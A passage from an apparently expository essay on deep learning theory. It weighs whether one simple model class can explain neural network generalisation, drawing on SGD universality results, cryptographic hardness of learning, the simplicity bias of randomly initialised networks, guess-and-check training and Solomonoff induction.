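Practical training lies between the two extremes, with batches of perhaps a hundred examples and gradients rounded to a limited number of digits. Let b be the batch size, and suppose that the computer rounds gradients, which lie between −1 and 1, to multiples of ρ. Abbe and colleagues showed that if bρ is below 1/8, SGD on a suitable network can again imitate any efficient learner. If bρ² is well above log n, SGD can do no more than a statistical-query learner. The range in between is an open problem. With ρ = 2^(−10), for example,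 SGD is universal for batches of fewer than 128 examples and is no longer universal once batches reach many millions.

The condition for universality lets the network count examples exactly. If a gradient encodes the share of a batch that has some property, that share is a multiple of 1/b, so a precision finer than 1/b gives the exact count. To extract a single example from these averages, the network counts how many inputs in a batch begin with 0 and how many with 1, picks one of the two at random in proportion to the counts, and repeats this with longer beginnings on fresh batches. Once only one example in a batch matches the chosen beginning, the counts reveal all its remaining bits. Under the opposite condition, ρ is much larger than 1/√b, which is roughly how far the average over a batch differs from the average over the whole distribution, so rounding hides the difference.

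Full-batch training on a fixed set of m examples is also universal if ρ is below 1/(8m). For the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10, 19 bits of precision would be enough. With sufficiently precise gradients, universality doesn't require some randomness in the choice of examples, which Abbe and Sandon had concluded was necessary. It is necessary when gradients are coarse or noisy.

Welper (2020), in *Universality of Gradient Descent Neural Network Training*, reached a related result for full-batch training. The result covers any network and any algorithm that computes the network's weights from the training data and eventually halts. Welper adds layers to the network so that gradient descent gives the original part exactly the weights the algorithm computes, in one more step than the algorithm takes. This method is further from ordinary training than Abbe and Sandon's because it blocks gradients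 at chosen points and replaces the usual update of some weights with jumps between the corners of a geometric figure. The loss also has to rise at times, and Welper's version in which it never rises needs layers large enough to store every possible input and output of the algorithm.

### Finding the algorithm by chance

All these constructions require someone to put the algorithm into the network before training. Even the network that tries out many programs needs a circuit to do so. Random starting weights would almost never produce such a circuit, because its size grows with the algorithm's running time. *Recurrent Convolutional Neural Networks Learn Succinct Learning Algorithms* (Goel, Kakade and colleagues, 2022) removed the need to put the algorithm in beforehand, for algorithms with short programs.

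Any algorithm can be written as a Turing machine, an idealised computer that reads and writes symbols on a tape, one cell at a time. A table with a fixed number of states, s, determines what the machine does next. Gaussian elimination, for example, needs only one fixed table, however long its inputs are. Each step changes the tape only near the current cell, and the same table applies at every cell and every step. A network can therefore imitate the machine by applying one small filter at every position in a layer and reusing that filter from layer to layer. The network may have trillions of units, but the number of different weights in the filter depends only on s.

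Goel and colleagues draw these shared weights at random from a small set of values and never train them. SGD changes only a separate memory layer, which starts at zero and stores the training examples, one per row. The shared weights encode a random program, which then runs on the stored data. For learners with at most s states, the chance of drawing a suitable program is at least s^(−cs²) for some constant c, regardless of the length of the inputs or the number of examples. One can therefore start again with new random weights until a program does well on held-out examples. With high probability, the result is almost as accurate as that of any learner with at most s states that runs within a given polynomial time limit. The method can thus learn parities from a number of examples proportional to the number of bits.

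Goel and colleagues say that the constants are much too large to be meaningful in practice. Even if c were 1, a machine with ten states would have a guaranteed chance of only 10^(−100) per draw. They also acknowledge that the random restarts do the searching, while the gradient steps only memorise data. Theorists already knew that one can match every short learning program by running them all and keeping the one that does best on held-out examples. Goel and colleagues showed that a fairly simple architecture with random starting weights can do the same.

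## Does universality rule out one simple class for all networks?

Abbe and Sandon's results show that no single class can explain every network. The network they constructed learns parities, while the ordinary network they trained did no better than guessing. A class that explained both would have to learn parities from a modest number of examples and also fail to do so.

One simple class might still learn everything that any network learns, from a comparable amount of data, even if it also learns more. Such a class would explain why networks succeed, though not why they fail. The argument against this weaker claim is longer and relies on an unproved assumption from cryptography.

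### The argument step by step

1. For every efficient learning algorithm, there is a network that SGD trains to about the same accuracy. This is Abbe and Sandon's theorem.
2. A class that learns everything any network learns must therefore learn whatever any efficient algorithm can learn. This is an inference from the theorem.
3. For any function that a small circuit computes, someone can build the circuit into a network's starting weights, so that the network gives the right answers before it sees any examples. This is a standard construction.
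4. The class must therefore contain every function with a small circuit, or a close approximation to it, and its rule must find the right one from a modest number of examples. This is also an inference, and it assumes that networks with built-in answers count.
5. A modest number of examples contains enough information to find a good small circuit. This is a theorem, since the counting formula applies.
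6. If one-way functions exist, no efficient algorithm can learn all small circuits. This is a theorem too, but nobody has proved the "if".
7. The class therefore has no efficient rule for choosing a function from data. This is an inference, and it is only as secure as the two assumptions above.

The argument depends on fixing the single class before a critic picks the network. This order may seem unfair, since Abbe and Sandon do not let the starting weights depend on the target.

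But their theorem still allows networks with built-in answers. An algorithm that ignores its data and always outputs the same function f is an efficient learner for the problem in which the target is always f, so the theorem provides a network for that algorithm. Excluding such networks requires restricting which algorithms count, as well as what the starting weights may depend on.

No single efficient network learns all small circuits either. Different networks can have different functions built in, but the class has to learn all of these functions from data alone, which is a harder problem than any one network has to solve.

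### Enough data, but no efficient search

One can describe a circuit by listing the two sources that feed each gate. With s gates, naming a source takes about log₂ s bits, so the list takes about 2s log₂ s bits. The order of the gates on the list does not matter, which saves about half of this and leaves about s log₂ s bits, or 133,000 for 10,000 gates. (Recording each gate's type, along with other small terms, adds at most about a third.) The counting formula then requires about 920,000 examples for an error of 0.1 with 95% probability, which is fewer than ImageNet has.

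The obstacle is computing time. A one-way function is easy to compute, but given an output, no efficient algorithm has more than a negligible chance of finding an input that produces it. Multiplying two large prime numbers is a standard candidate. A proof that one-way functions exist would also prove that P ≠ NP, which is an open problem.

Cryptographers can turn any one-way function into a generator that stretches a short random key into a string twice as long, which no efficient test can tell from random bits. *How to Construct Random Functions* (Goldreich, Goldwasser and Micali, 1986) used such a generator to build functions that look random. Suppose the generator turns a 128-bit key k into 256 bits, with first half G₀(k) and second half G₁(k). To compute f_k on an input, we start with k and read the input from left to right, replacing the current key with its G₀ at each 0 and its G₁ at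 each 1. The label is the first bit of the final key. For the input 011, the final key is G₁(G₁(G₀(k))).

An input of 128 bits takes only 128 rounds, so a small circuit can compute f_k. But without the key, no efficient test can distinguish f_k's labels from coin tosses.

A learner that did well on f_k would be such a test. Suppose an efficient learner reached 60% accuracy. Someone could train it on examples from an unknown function and try it on 1,000 new inputs. If the labels were random, it would get about 500 right and hardly ever more than 550. With f_k, it would get about 600 right. Its score would therefore distinguish f_k from a random function, which the construction rules out.

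The counting formula requires about 920 examples for these functions, because there are only 2¹²⁸ keys. One could in principle try every key and keep one that fits those examples, but at a trillion keys a second this would take about ten billion billion years.

*Cryptographic Limitations on Learning Boolean Formulae and Finite Automata* (Kearns and Valiant, 1994) proved that much simpler functions are also hard to learn, under assumptions such as the difficulty of factoring. These include functions computed by threshold circuits with a fixed number of layers, which are in effect small neural networks. The result holds whatever form the learner's answer takes. Goel and colleagues cite this work for the claim that no efficient algorithm can always compete with the best polynomial-size network. They therefore compare their own network with the best short learning program, which is an easier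 standard.

The cryptographic assumption is essential to the argument. Hirahara and Nanashima (2023) study "Pessiland", a hypothetical world in which some problems in NP are hard even on typical instances but one-way functions do not exist. They show that one generic algorithm, universal extrapolation, could solve various learning tasks efficiently in such a world.

### What the argument leaves standing

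The argument excludes a universal class that is both efficient and informative. If we drop the efficiency requirement, we can still use the class of all small circuits, which has a good guarantee. But this class does little to identify which functions networks learn. For example, its guarantee also covers f_k, which no efficiently trained network could learn without some advance information about the key.

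A more promising class consists of all learning programs up to a certain length, each with a time limit. It covers every learner with a short description. Searching it by the held-out test described earlier takes little data but a great deal of computation:

| Length of the learning program | Held-out examples needed | Programs to run |
|---|---|---|
| 40 bits | about 6,300 | about a trillion |
| 8,000 bits (one kilobyte) | about 1.1 million | a number with more than 2,400 digits |

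With the number of examples in the table, there is a 95% probability that the chosen program is at most 0.1 less accurate than the best one. The number of examples comes from Hoeffding's inequality, and the number of programs doubles with every bit added to the program length. For any fixed program length, neither number grows with the length of the inputs, so theorists still count the method as efficient.

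Universality does not rule out the class of short programs, because most networks with a large circuit built in have no short description, while ordinary training from random weights does. Goel and colleagues note that the source code of a learning program may take up kilobytes, while the parameters of modern models approach terabytes. But the class also includes Gaussian elimination, which learns parities, so it does not show where ordinary networks fail.

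Furman (2026), in *Deep learning as program synthesis*, defends a similar single explanation, that deep learning works because training is a tractable search for simple programs built from reusable parts. Furman suggests that networks cope with high-dimensional data because they are suited to the tiny subset of functions that have efficient programs. This cannot be the whole explanation, because the functions f_k have efficient programs but no efficient learner. The explanation also needs a condition that separates the programs training can find from those it can't. Furman acknowledges that program search is intractable in general and that the hypothesis still has to explain how gradient descent carries it out efficiently.

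### Do hand-built networks count?

One objection is that a theory of generalisation in practice need only cover the networks engineers train. Engineers usually draw the starting weights at random, and nobody trains networks with a learning algorithm built into those weights. On this view, such specially constructed networks are irrelevant to the theory.

Abbe and Sandon distinguish two questions. One is whether a network can learn a particular function from random starting weights. The other is whether some choice of starting weights lets it learn an unknown function from a given class. They answer the second question with their universality theorem, but have only partial results and a conjecture for random starting weights.

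The conjecture uses the average squared correlation between the target h and the function G that a network computes before training:

Pred(h) = E_G [ (E_X h(X)G(X))² ].

The inner average is over inputs, and the outer one is over random starting weights. Abbe and Sandon conjecture that if this number shrinks faster than any fixed power of 1/n, gradient descent and SGD will fail to learn h in polynomially many steps, even without added noise.

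For parities, symmetry limits this number. If G's outputs lie between −1 and 1, its squared correlations with all parities add up to at most 1. Random weights in a fully connected network favour no input position, so all parities of k positions have the same average squared correlation with G. With 30 input bits, Pred is therefore at most 1/4,060 for a parity of three positions and 1/155,000,000 for fifteen. If the conjecture is right, ordinary networks with random weights are not universal, and the objection succeeds for them.

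There is a similar gap between what networks can express and what they learn. *Approximation is expensive, but the lunch is cheap* (Hoogland, 2023) discusses fractal-like functions that deep networks can express much more efficiently than shallow ones. In practice, training does not find these functions. The fact that a small network can express a function is therefore weak evidence that ordinary training will learn it.

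However, random starting weights alone do not determine what kind of learner a network is. Goel and colleagues' network also starts from random weights, but its architecture lets it match any short learning program. The scale of the weights matters too. Vaintrob's *Generalization and infinite width* cites experiments by Liu and colleagues in which networks learning modular addition generalised better when their starting weights were small. In the Bayesian theory of very wide networks, changing the scaling can determine whether a network needs polynomially many examples or far more.

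A commenter under the post *Maybe I was too harsh on deep learning theory (three days ago)*, who mentions joint work with Vaintrob, says that any good theory of Bayesian networks should be able to distinguish between Gaussian priors of different scales. The commenter adds that simplicity in this setting means circuit size, not Kolmogorov complexity. Thus a single class for all randomly initialised networks faces counterexamples, even if hand-built networks are excluded.

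### Pretrained weights are not random

One reply to the objection itself is that many networks in use do not start each new task from random weights. Developers first train a language model on a large body of text, then fine-tune it by training it further on a narrower task. Fine-tuning starts from the pretrained weights, which are far from random and might contain a learning procedure.

In-context learning provides evidence that they can. The network picks up a task from examples in its prompt while its weights stay fixed. In *What Can Transformers Learn In-Context?*, Garg, Tsipras and colleagues (2022) trained transformers, the type of network behind most language models, from random weights with no fitting method built in. Each prompt contained inputs and outputs of a new random linear function, followed by another input. The trained network predicted the missing output about as accurately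 as least squares, the standard method for fitting linear functions.

This answers part of the objection, since ordinary training can produce weights that carry out a learning algorithm, but it does not show that training can produce every efficient one. *Understanding In-Context Learning in Transformers and LLMs by Learning to Learn Discrete Functions* (Bhattamishra et al., 2023) found that small transformers trained for the task came close to the best possible learner on simple kinds of Boolean function but failed on parities. A current language model with access to a computer can write a program for Gaussian elimination and run it on the examples, but then the program does the learning.

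In-context learning also differs from the process in Abbe and Sandon's theorem. Their network stores examples by changing its weights, while a language model reads them from the prompt. A model's success with examples in a prompt therefore doesn't show what it would learn from fine-tuning on them.

A defender of a single class can also treat pretraining and fine-tuning as one long run that starts from random weights. This is reasonable, but the definition of the class then has to account for the pretraining data. Two models with the same architecture and random start may learn a new task very differently if one was pretrained on program code and the other on photographs. A short definition that leaves out these data would miss much of what determines how the models generalise.

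Goel and colleagues describe a theoretical counterpart to pretraining. Their method can search for a learning algorithm that does well across several problems and reuse it on later ones. What the network then learns easily depends on those earlier problems as well as its architecture.

### Restricting the networks first

A weaker alternative is to find a separate simple class for each restricted family of networks. A network that learns parities then does not refute an explanation that covers only networks that don't learn them.

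In a related proposal, Hoogland argues that classical learning theory fails to give strong guarantees because it studies learning in too much generality. Hoogland says theorists should therefore study natural kinds of target function and break the model class into "learnable" subclasses, much as thermodynamics groups the countless microscopic states of a gas into a few macroscopic ones. These subclasses divide the models that a single architecture can produce, whereas families divide networks by how people build and train them. The two approaches are compatible, but a subclass explains generalisation only if training tends to produce models in it.

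The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has similarly asked researchers which training conditions reliably lead to which outcomes. The conditions it lists are the scale of the starting weights, the learning-rate schedule, the order of the data and bottlenecks in the architecture. Answers could show where to draw the boundaries between families, although they would not supply a model class for each one.

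A useful restriction has to make some step in the argument for universality fail. Noisy full-batch gradient descent can't imitate every efficient algorithm, because it can't learn parities whatever the starting weights. But someone could still build a single target function into those weights. To prevent that, the definition of the family also has to specify how the starting weights are chosen, for example by independent random draws in a standard architecture.

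Vaintrob and Hänni's wide networks avoid the conflict in another way. Their matching class is the functions computed by polynomial-size networks of fixed depth, and at sufficient depth this is the kind of class that cryptography suggests is hard to learn efficiently. This doesn't contradict their theorem, which is about how many examples Bayesian updating needs, not how much computing time. Vaintrob and Hänni do not claim that practical training methods find the Bayesian solution. If the cryptographic assumptions hold, no efficient method can always find it at such depths.

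## Do ordinary networks share one preference for simple functions?

Wilson's bound explains why a trained network with a short description generalises, but not why training produces such a network. One possible reason is that random weights already give simple functions far more often than complicated ones. If this holds for all ordinary networks, they might share one preference, and that preference would be a candidate for the single model class. Experiments on small networks partly support this idea. They show a strong preference for simplicity in many architectures, but its strength depends on the starting weights, and different architectures favour different functions.

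### From random weights to functions

Each setting of a network's weights gives one function, but many settings can give the same function. If we draw the weights at random many times, the share of draws that produce a function f approaches its probability under random weights, P(f).

A single unit with two input bits shows how uneven these probabilities can be. The unit multiplies each bit by a weight, adds the products, and outputs 1 if the total is positive and 0 otherwise. Its outputs on the inputs 00, 01, 10 and 11 form a four-bit string. If both weights are positive, the string is 0111, and if both are negative, it is 0000. If the weights are drawn independently from the same distribution, symmetric about zero, each of these cases has probability 1/4. If the signs differ, the output on 11 depends on which weight is larger in magnitude, which gives four more strings with probability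 1/8 each. The other ten strings never appear, including 0110, the parity of the two bits.

In *Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?*, Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2023) cite a proof that such a unit is equally likely to produce each possible number of ones, however many inputs it has. With seven input bits, the number of ones can be anything from 0 to 127, so the function that always outputs 0 has probability 1/128. If all functions of seven bits were equally likely, its probability would be 1/2^128.

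For deeper networks, the claim is that P(f) is at most about 2^(−aK(f)+b), where K(f) is an estimate of the function's Kolmogorov complexity, and a and b are constants that don't depend on f. The effect of this limit depends on a, because the number of functions with complexity K grows roughly as 2^K. If a is 1 and functions come close to the limit, the two exponentials cancel, and random weights produce every level of complexity about equally often. If a is 0.9 instead, a single function of complexity 20 is 2^90 times as probable as one of complexity 120, but there are 2^100 times as many functions of complexity 120. Random weights therefore produce complexity 120 about a thousand times as often as complexity 20.

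P(f) is also a weighting set before anyone sees the data, so it can replace the description-length weights in the counting formula. A function that random network weights produce fairly often then needs few examples.

### The Boolean experiments

Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025) measured this preference in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, using functions that map seven bits to one. There are 128 possible inputs, so each function is a string of 128 output bits, and there are 2^128 functions, or about 3 × 10^38. Because no program can compute Kolmogorov complexity exactly, they estimated it with a measure based on Lempel–Ziv compression, which counts the distinct patterns needed to build up a string. They averaged the counts from reading the string forwards and backwards, then multiplied by 7, the base-2 logarithm of its length. A function with complexity 31.5 therefore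 has an average of 4.5 patterns across the two readings, and one with complexity 101.5 has 14.5.

The network had ten layers of 40 tanh units, each of which maps its total input to a value between −1 and 1. Mingard and colleagues drew the weights 100 million times from a Gaussian distribution with standard deviation σ = 1. The resulting functions were spread almost evenly over the range of complexities, as expected if a is close to 1.

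They then trained the network on 64 of the 128 inputs and tested it on the rest. About 18 billion billion functions fit any such training set. For each target function, they trained from 1,000 random starts and stopped each run once the network had every training label right. The networks did far better than chance on simple targets, and the function they found most often was usually simpler than the target. The networks did poorly on very complex targets.

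To compare training with random sampling, suppose that training picks among the functions that fit the data, each with probability proportional to P(f). As in the proof of the counting formula, a function with error ε fits m random examples with probability about (1 − ε)^m, which is about 0.1% for 10% error and 64 examples. Mingard and colleagues estimated this probability at each level of complexity from the five most accurate functions at that level, then multiplied it by the probability that random weights produce that complexity. Without using any information about SGD, the product closely predicted the complexity of the functions that SGD found, for training sets of 32, 64 and 100 examples and for targets of low, medium and high complexity.

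### Weakening the preference

Many earlier studies found a preference for simplicity in random networks but could not change it much, so some other property of the networks might have caused the good generalisation. Mingard and colleagues varied this preference by raising σ from 1 to as much as 8. In a deep tanh network, this leads to what physicists call a chaotic regime, where small differences between inputs grow from layer to layer. In the limit of infinite width, infinite depth and very large weights, the outputs on different inputs become independent coin tosses, so all functions are equally likely.

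At σ = 8 the network was still far from that limit. Mingard and colleagues estimate that the simplest functions were about 10^25 times as probable as the average function. But complex functions so outnumber simple ones that random weights still mostly gave complex functions. After training, the σ = 8 network had clearly higher test error on simple targets than the σ = 1 network, and the functions it learned were typically more complex than the target. The gap in test error shrank for complex targets, where both networks did badly.

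In a further test with 100 training inputs and 10,000 samples, the σ = 1 network never found a function with complexity above about 70, and the σ = 8 network never found one below about 70. Image networks showed a similar trend. When Mingard and colleagues trained networks with two, five and ten layers on 1,000 MNIST images and on 5,000 CIFAR-10 images, the test error rose with σ and with depth.

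This is good evidence that a weak preference for simplicity is not enough for good generalisation. Larger starting weights also change how training proceeds, so the experiment does not perfectly isolate the effect of the preference. But the prediction from random sampling worked for the σ = 8 network too, which suggests that the change in P(f) caused most of the drop in generalisation.

The control applies less widely than the claim it supports. Many modern networks use the ReLU function, which leaves positive totals unchanged and replaces negative ones with 0. P(f) barely changes with σ in these networks, so this experiment can't be repeated on them. Mingard (2025) adds in the thesis *Generalisation & Optimisation in Neural Networks* that strong weight decay can move a network's weights far from their starting values. P(f) at the start then poorly predicts what the network learns.

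The thesis also gives a theoretical reason why the strength of the preference matters. If there are about 2^K functions of complexity K, each with probability about 2^(−K), then P(f) is roughly proportional to 1/rank, where rank orders functions from most to least probable. This pattern is called Zipf's law. Mingard considers probabilities that fall more slowly, as 1/rank^α with α below 1, and a learner that picks among the functions that fit its data in proportion to P(f). For very large input sets, Mingard proves a lower limit on this learner's test error that holds even if the ranking is the best possible one for the target. With α = 1/2 and training on half of all inputs, the error is at least 29%.

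### Equally strong preferences for different functions

Mingard found Zipf's law in fully connected, convolutional and residual networks, in transformers and in networks for graph data, but the first three types ranked the functions in different orders. The law describes how steeply the probabilities fall, not which functions come first. As an extreme example, Mingard describes a learner that can follow Zipf's law even though it treats every pair of different inputs as equally similar.

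Simplicity does not determine the order of preference either. Mingard and colleagues' 2023 version includes a test on functions of five bits, with 16 of the 32 inputs used for training. Two of the targets were simple. One had the outputs 0011 repeated eight times, which copies the fourth bit. The other had 1001 repeated eight times, which checks whether the fourth and fifth bits are equal and so is their parity with the labels swapped. The network with σ = 1 learned the first but generalised less well on the second, which had not appeared once in 100 million random draws. On the parity of all five bits, the network did worse than chance. The formula for P(f) allows for such cases because it gives only an upper limit. With seven bits and 100 of the 128 inputs used for training, the network generalised well on both kinds of function.

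Teney, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?*, changed networks' preference for simple functions by changing the activation function, which each unit applies to the weighted sum of its inputs. They represented this function as about 50 points joined by straight lines and adjusted the points' heights in two nested loops. The inner loop trained a freshly initialised network with the current activation function held fixed. The outer loop changed the activation function to reduce the loss on held-out examples. To measure a trained network's complexity, they moved in a straight line from one training input to another and added up the rises and falls in the output.

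The search for new activation functions gained almost nothing over ReLU on image classification with MNIST, Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothing), CIFAR-10 and a set of house numbers. When the search started from ReLU, it ended close to GELU, a smooth variant already in wide use. Teney and colleagues then used the same images but had the network output the category number as a single quantity. On this task, the new activation functions gave clearly higher accuracy than ReLU, and the networks that used them computed more complex functions.

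They found a similar contrast on 16 tabular datasets, which have columns such as dates and categories. A small change in one column, such as the day of the week, can change the right answer abruptly. Ordinary networks generally did worse than decision trees, which split the data by a series of yes-or-no questions. New activation functions closed the gap. The best level of complexity varied between datasets, and low complexity and ReLU worked well on some.

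Part of the gain may come from something other than complexity, since the search selected functions for accuracy, not for a particular complexity. On the house numbers, ReLU and the new functions gave different accuracies at the same measured complexity. Either way, the results count against a single preference shared by all randomly initialised networks, because replacing the activation function changed which tasks a network did well on.

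Mingard and colleagues accept a limit of this kind by separating two questions and addressing only the first. The first-order question is why networks able to memorise their data generalise at all. The second-order question is how to make a network that already generalises do better, for instance by choosing another architecture. Ard Louis, a co-author, writes in an article for the University of Oxford that their findings are too broad to fully explain why some architectures outperform others on particular data. He suggests that further preferences come from symmetries, such as the one convolutional networks have because they use the same filters all over an image.

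A preference for simple functions that all architectures share does not explain why one architecture learns problems that another does not. A simple model class that explains generalisation must therefore also account for the differences between architectures.

### Architecture or optimiser?

P(f) depends on the architecture and the distribution of the starting weights, but not on gradient descent. If P(f) explains generalisation, SGD matters mainly because it quickly finds a function that fits the data. Mingard and colleagues support this with an earlier comparison of several architectures on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and film reviews. To a first approximation, SGD found each function as often as random sampling would among the functions that fit the data.

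A more direct test is guess-and-check training, which keeps drawing random weights until the network fits all the training data. *How Uniform Random Weights Induce Non-uniform Bias* (Buzaglo et al., 2024) proves that the number of examples this method needs grows with ln(1/p), where p is the probability that random weights compute the target. The method takes at most 1/p draws on average, so in effect it chooses from about 1/p functions, and the counting formula applies to a class of that size. If p is one in 100 million, just over 200 examples are enough for an error of 0.1 with 95% probability.

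The number of draws needed is a much bigger obstacle. A function that labels inputs by coin tosses fits 32 examples with two categories only about once in 4.3 billion tries. This restricts experiments to small training sets, and their results conflict. Chiang and colleagues reported in 2022 that guess-and-check generalised about as well as gradient descent and improved with width. Peleg and Hein, in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture* (2024), used at most 32 training examples and found that gradient descent did better. Extra width helped gradient descent but not guess-and-check, and extra depth harmed both. They attributed the earlier result to how Chiang and colleagues had initialised the networks and normalised the loss.

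Yang and colleagues (2026) used larger datasets and a sampling technique from physics. In many of their cases, typical networks with a low training loss generalised about as well as those found by SGD, or better. Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026), in *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, suspected that the amount of data explained the conflict. They studied networks with 76,000 to 152,000 weights, each either +1 or −1, and training sets of 30, 300 and 600 images. There are too many weight settings to list, so they used a random walk that changes a few weights at a time and penalises combinations of training and test accuracy it has already visited often. Once the visits even out, the accumulated penalties show how many settings have each combination. Across three architectures and two datasets, the advantage of gradient descent over random drawing generally shrank as the training set grew.

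This is a plausible way to reconcile the experiments, but 600 images are only 1% of the MNIST training set, and ordinary weights are not restricted to two values. It also does not settle what effects width and depth have.

Alexander, Ran-Milo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?*, answered that question for a simplified problem. The learner has to reconstruct an unknown matrix of low rank, meaning that a few rows determine all the others, from a limited number of measurements. The network is a product of weight matrices, with or without an activation function between them. They prove opposite results for width and depth:

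- As width grows, guess-and-check becomes no better than drawing the weights once and ignoring the training data. This holds for activation functions that change sign with their input, such as tanh, and for networks without an activation function.
- As depth grows, guess-and-check generalises perfectly in the limit. This holds without an activation function, for Gaussian weights rescaled so that the product of the matrices keeps a fixed size.

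Intuitively, the difference arises because the entries in a very wide product of random matrices become nearly independent, so measuring some of them gives almost no information about the rest. A long product of random matrices is usually close to a rank-one matrix, so depth favours low rank. Earlier work had proved that gradient descent generalises well on this kind of problem, so the result for width is a proven case where the optimiser is needed. The result does not cover ReLU.

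Madhow and Wang (2026), in *Deep lifts*, proved a result for deep ReLU networks with continuous weights. They consider a network of width W and depth D whose weights come uniformly from all settings, within fixed limits, that fit n training examples to a small tolerance. Suppose a smaller network of width w and depth d can compute the target. Then, with high probability, the share of new inputs on which the large network misses the target by more than the tolerance is at most of the order

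w·d·W·D / n,

up to logarithmic factors and a factor for the numbers of inputs and outputs.

The proof embeds the small network in the large one by reserving w units in each layer and keeping the other units' signals out of them. This restricts only about wW of the roughly W² weights per layer, and the rest can take almost any value. Good networks therefore occupy at least a certain share of all weight settings. The share of bad settings that fit all n examples shrinks exponentially with n, so with enough data, good settings far outnumber bad ones among those that fit.

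The number of examples required is still large. If w = 10, d = 3, W = 1,000 and D = 10, the product is 300,000, so an error of 0.1 takes about three million examples even without the extra factors. The guarantee also weakens as the large network gets wider. Madhow and Wang extend it to data with some wrong labels, but the error bound is then on the order of W times the share of wrong labels. For a width of 1,000, one wrong label in a thousand makes the bound useless.

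A small ReLU network can compute any parity by adding up the chosen bits and applying a zigzag function to the sum. The theorem therefore implies that guess-and-check on a moderately larger network, given unlimited time, would learn parities from polynomially many examples, unlike SGD on ordinary networks. At least for parities, training does not find the functions that fit the data and are common under random weights, so a model class based on P(f) alone would wrongly predict that SGD succeeds.

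## Could short programs be the one model class?

A program can compute any function that a trained network computes, so a preference for short programs could in principle apply to networks of any architecture. In 1964 Ray Solomonoff described a learner with this preference, and some researchers regard it as the ideal that modern AI systems approximate. Its guarantees limit how much any network can outperform it. They do not show that networks come close to it, or which problems a particular network will fail to learn.

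### A vote among all programs

Solomonoff induction predicts the next bit of a sequence. It gives every program of ℓ bits the weight 2^(−ℓ), which is the chance of producing that program by tossing a coin for each bit. It then drops every program whose output disagrees with the data so far, and gives each possible next bit a probability proportional to the total weight of the remaining programs that predict it. Mingard and colleagues explain that the underlying question is how likely a universal computer is to produce a given output from a random program.

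Suppose that only three programs existed:

- "Print 0 forever" has 3 bits and weight 1/8.
- "Print 01 over and over" has 4 bits and weight 1/16.
- "Print eight zeros, then 1 forever" has 10 bits and weight 1/1,024.

If the third program generates the data, the first bit is 0, which all three programs output. On the second bit, the programs that output 0 have 129/193 of the weight, so the learner gives 0 a probability of 67%. The bit is 0, which eliminates the second program. After eight zeros, the first program has 128 times the weight of the third, so the learner gives another 0 a probability of 99.2%. The ninth bit is 1, which eliminates the first program and leaves only the third, so every later prediction is right.

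The usual penalty for such predictions is the log loss. If the learner gave probability p to the bit that occurred, it loses log₂(1/p) bits. In the example it loses 0.58 bits on the second bit and 7.01 on the ninth, or 7.59 in total.

With all programs included, let M(x) be the total weight of those whose output begins with x. The probabilities the learner gives successive bits of x multiply to at least M(x), so its total loss is at most log₂(1/M(x)). A program of ℓ bits that outputs x contributes 2^(−ℓ) to M(x), so the loss is at most ℓ. Whenever the learner gives the correct bit a probability of one half or less, its loss on that bit is at least 1. It can make at most 40 such mistakes on a sequence generated by a 40-bit program, however long the sequence is.

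The programs can also output probabilities instead of definite bits. *Solomonoff induction* (Sterkenburg, 2026) gives a general regret bound for any weighted vote. On every sequence, the vote's total loss exceeds that of a competitor with weight w by at most log₂(1/w). The bound holds even if the examples are not independent draws from one source.

### Simplicity relative to what is already known

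Ebtekar and colleagues argue that an explanation of generalisation must ultimately rest on a preference of this kind. By the No Free Lunch counting argument, a learner without any preference learns nothing, and past experience cannot supply the first preference. They illustrate this with a toy model of evolution in which each creature has one fixed function modulo 19 and survives a day only if that function gives the right answer for that day's input. After three days, all survivors have answered three inputs correctly. But if the first population contained every function equally often, only one in 19 of these survivors lives through the fourth day, which is no better than chance. They suggest that real evolution could start because molecules form simple computing devices more often than complicated ones.

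They replace simplicity with accessibility, because a description's length depends on what the reader already has. The text of *Hamlet* is long, but a short command is enough to fetch it on a computer with internet access. Ebtekar and colleagues therefore give the universal computer a store of background information, q, and weight programs by their length when they can look things up in q. They call this an information vantage point. Let M^q be the resulting learner, and L its total log loss on data x. Their Theorem 3 compares it with any predictor whose code is p:

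L(M^q, x) − L(p, x) ≤ MI^q(p : x) + c.

The constant c depends only on the universal computer. MI^q(p : x) is the mutual information between the code and the data, which here is the number of bits of loss the learner would save if it had p as well as q.

The proof is that a learner with p in its store could run p, so it would do at most a constant number of bits worse than p. The advantage of p over M^q is therefore at most what M^q would gain from having p, plus a constant. For example, a program can beat M^q by about 1,000 bits on 1,000 future coin tosses, but only because its code contains the results. A further theorem limits how anyone could obtain such a program. If r bits of new code, with access to q and to random numbers, generate the predictor, then the predictor's mutual information with the data is on average at most about r bits.

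This justifies the preference without assuming that the world is simple. Ebtekar and colleagues accept that M^q may predict badly, and claim only that no realistic alternative would do much better. Explaining why networks generalise would also require a limit on how much worse than M^q a network can be, which the theorem does not provide.

For that part, Ebtekar and colleagues rely on evidence they call preliminary. Transformers that write out intermediate steps are getting closer to being able to run any program. Random weights are more likely to produce functions that much narrower networks can compute, and small networks are closely related to small circuits. Several researchers have compared the in-context learning of large language models to Bayesian inference. Grau-Moya and colleagues went further and trained a network on data from random, time-limited programs to approximate Solomonoff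 induction. Ebtekar and colleagues point out that even this training data cannot fully explain the network's success on new inputs, since some preference must have existed before training. They leave open whether the preference for narrow networks extends to all short programs, and what it means for practical training.

### The shortest network that fits

Chatterjee and Sudijono (2026), in *Neural Networks Generalize on Low Complexity Data*, prove a generalisation guarantee for feedforward networks that refers to actual programs. They define a small programming language with variables, addition, comparisons, if-statements and loops, and show how to turn each program into a ReLU network that gives the same answers for all inputs up to a chosen size N. The network can be enormous, but its weights repeat, and their encoding of networks stores a repeated pattern once, with the number of repetitions.

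Suppose the program has L statements and V variables, and no variable ever exceeds B. The network's description then has at most on the order of L³V² ln B bits. Now let a learner see n random inputs with the program's answers and choose the network with the shortest description that fits them all. Its average error is at most on the order of

L³V² ln B / n.

The proof uses the counting argument from the theory of small classes. The number of networks with descriptions of up to s bits is at most exponential in s, and the translated program is one of them. The learner chooses a network whose description is no longer than the translated program's, so its choice comes from the same small set.

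The main example is testing whether a number up to N is prime. The error is then on the order of (ln N)/n. About one number in ln N is prime, so a network that always answers "not prime" has an error of about 1/ln N. The guarantee is therefore informative when n is well above (ln N)².

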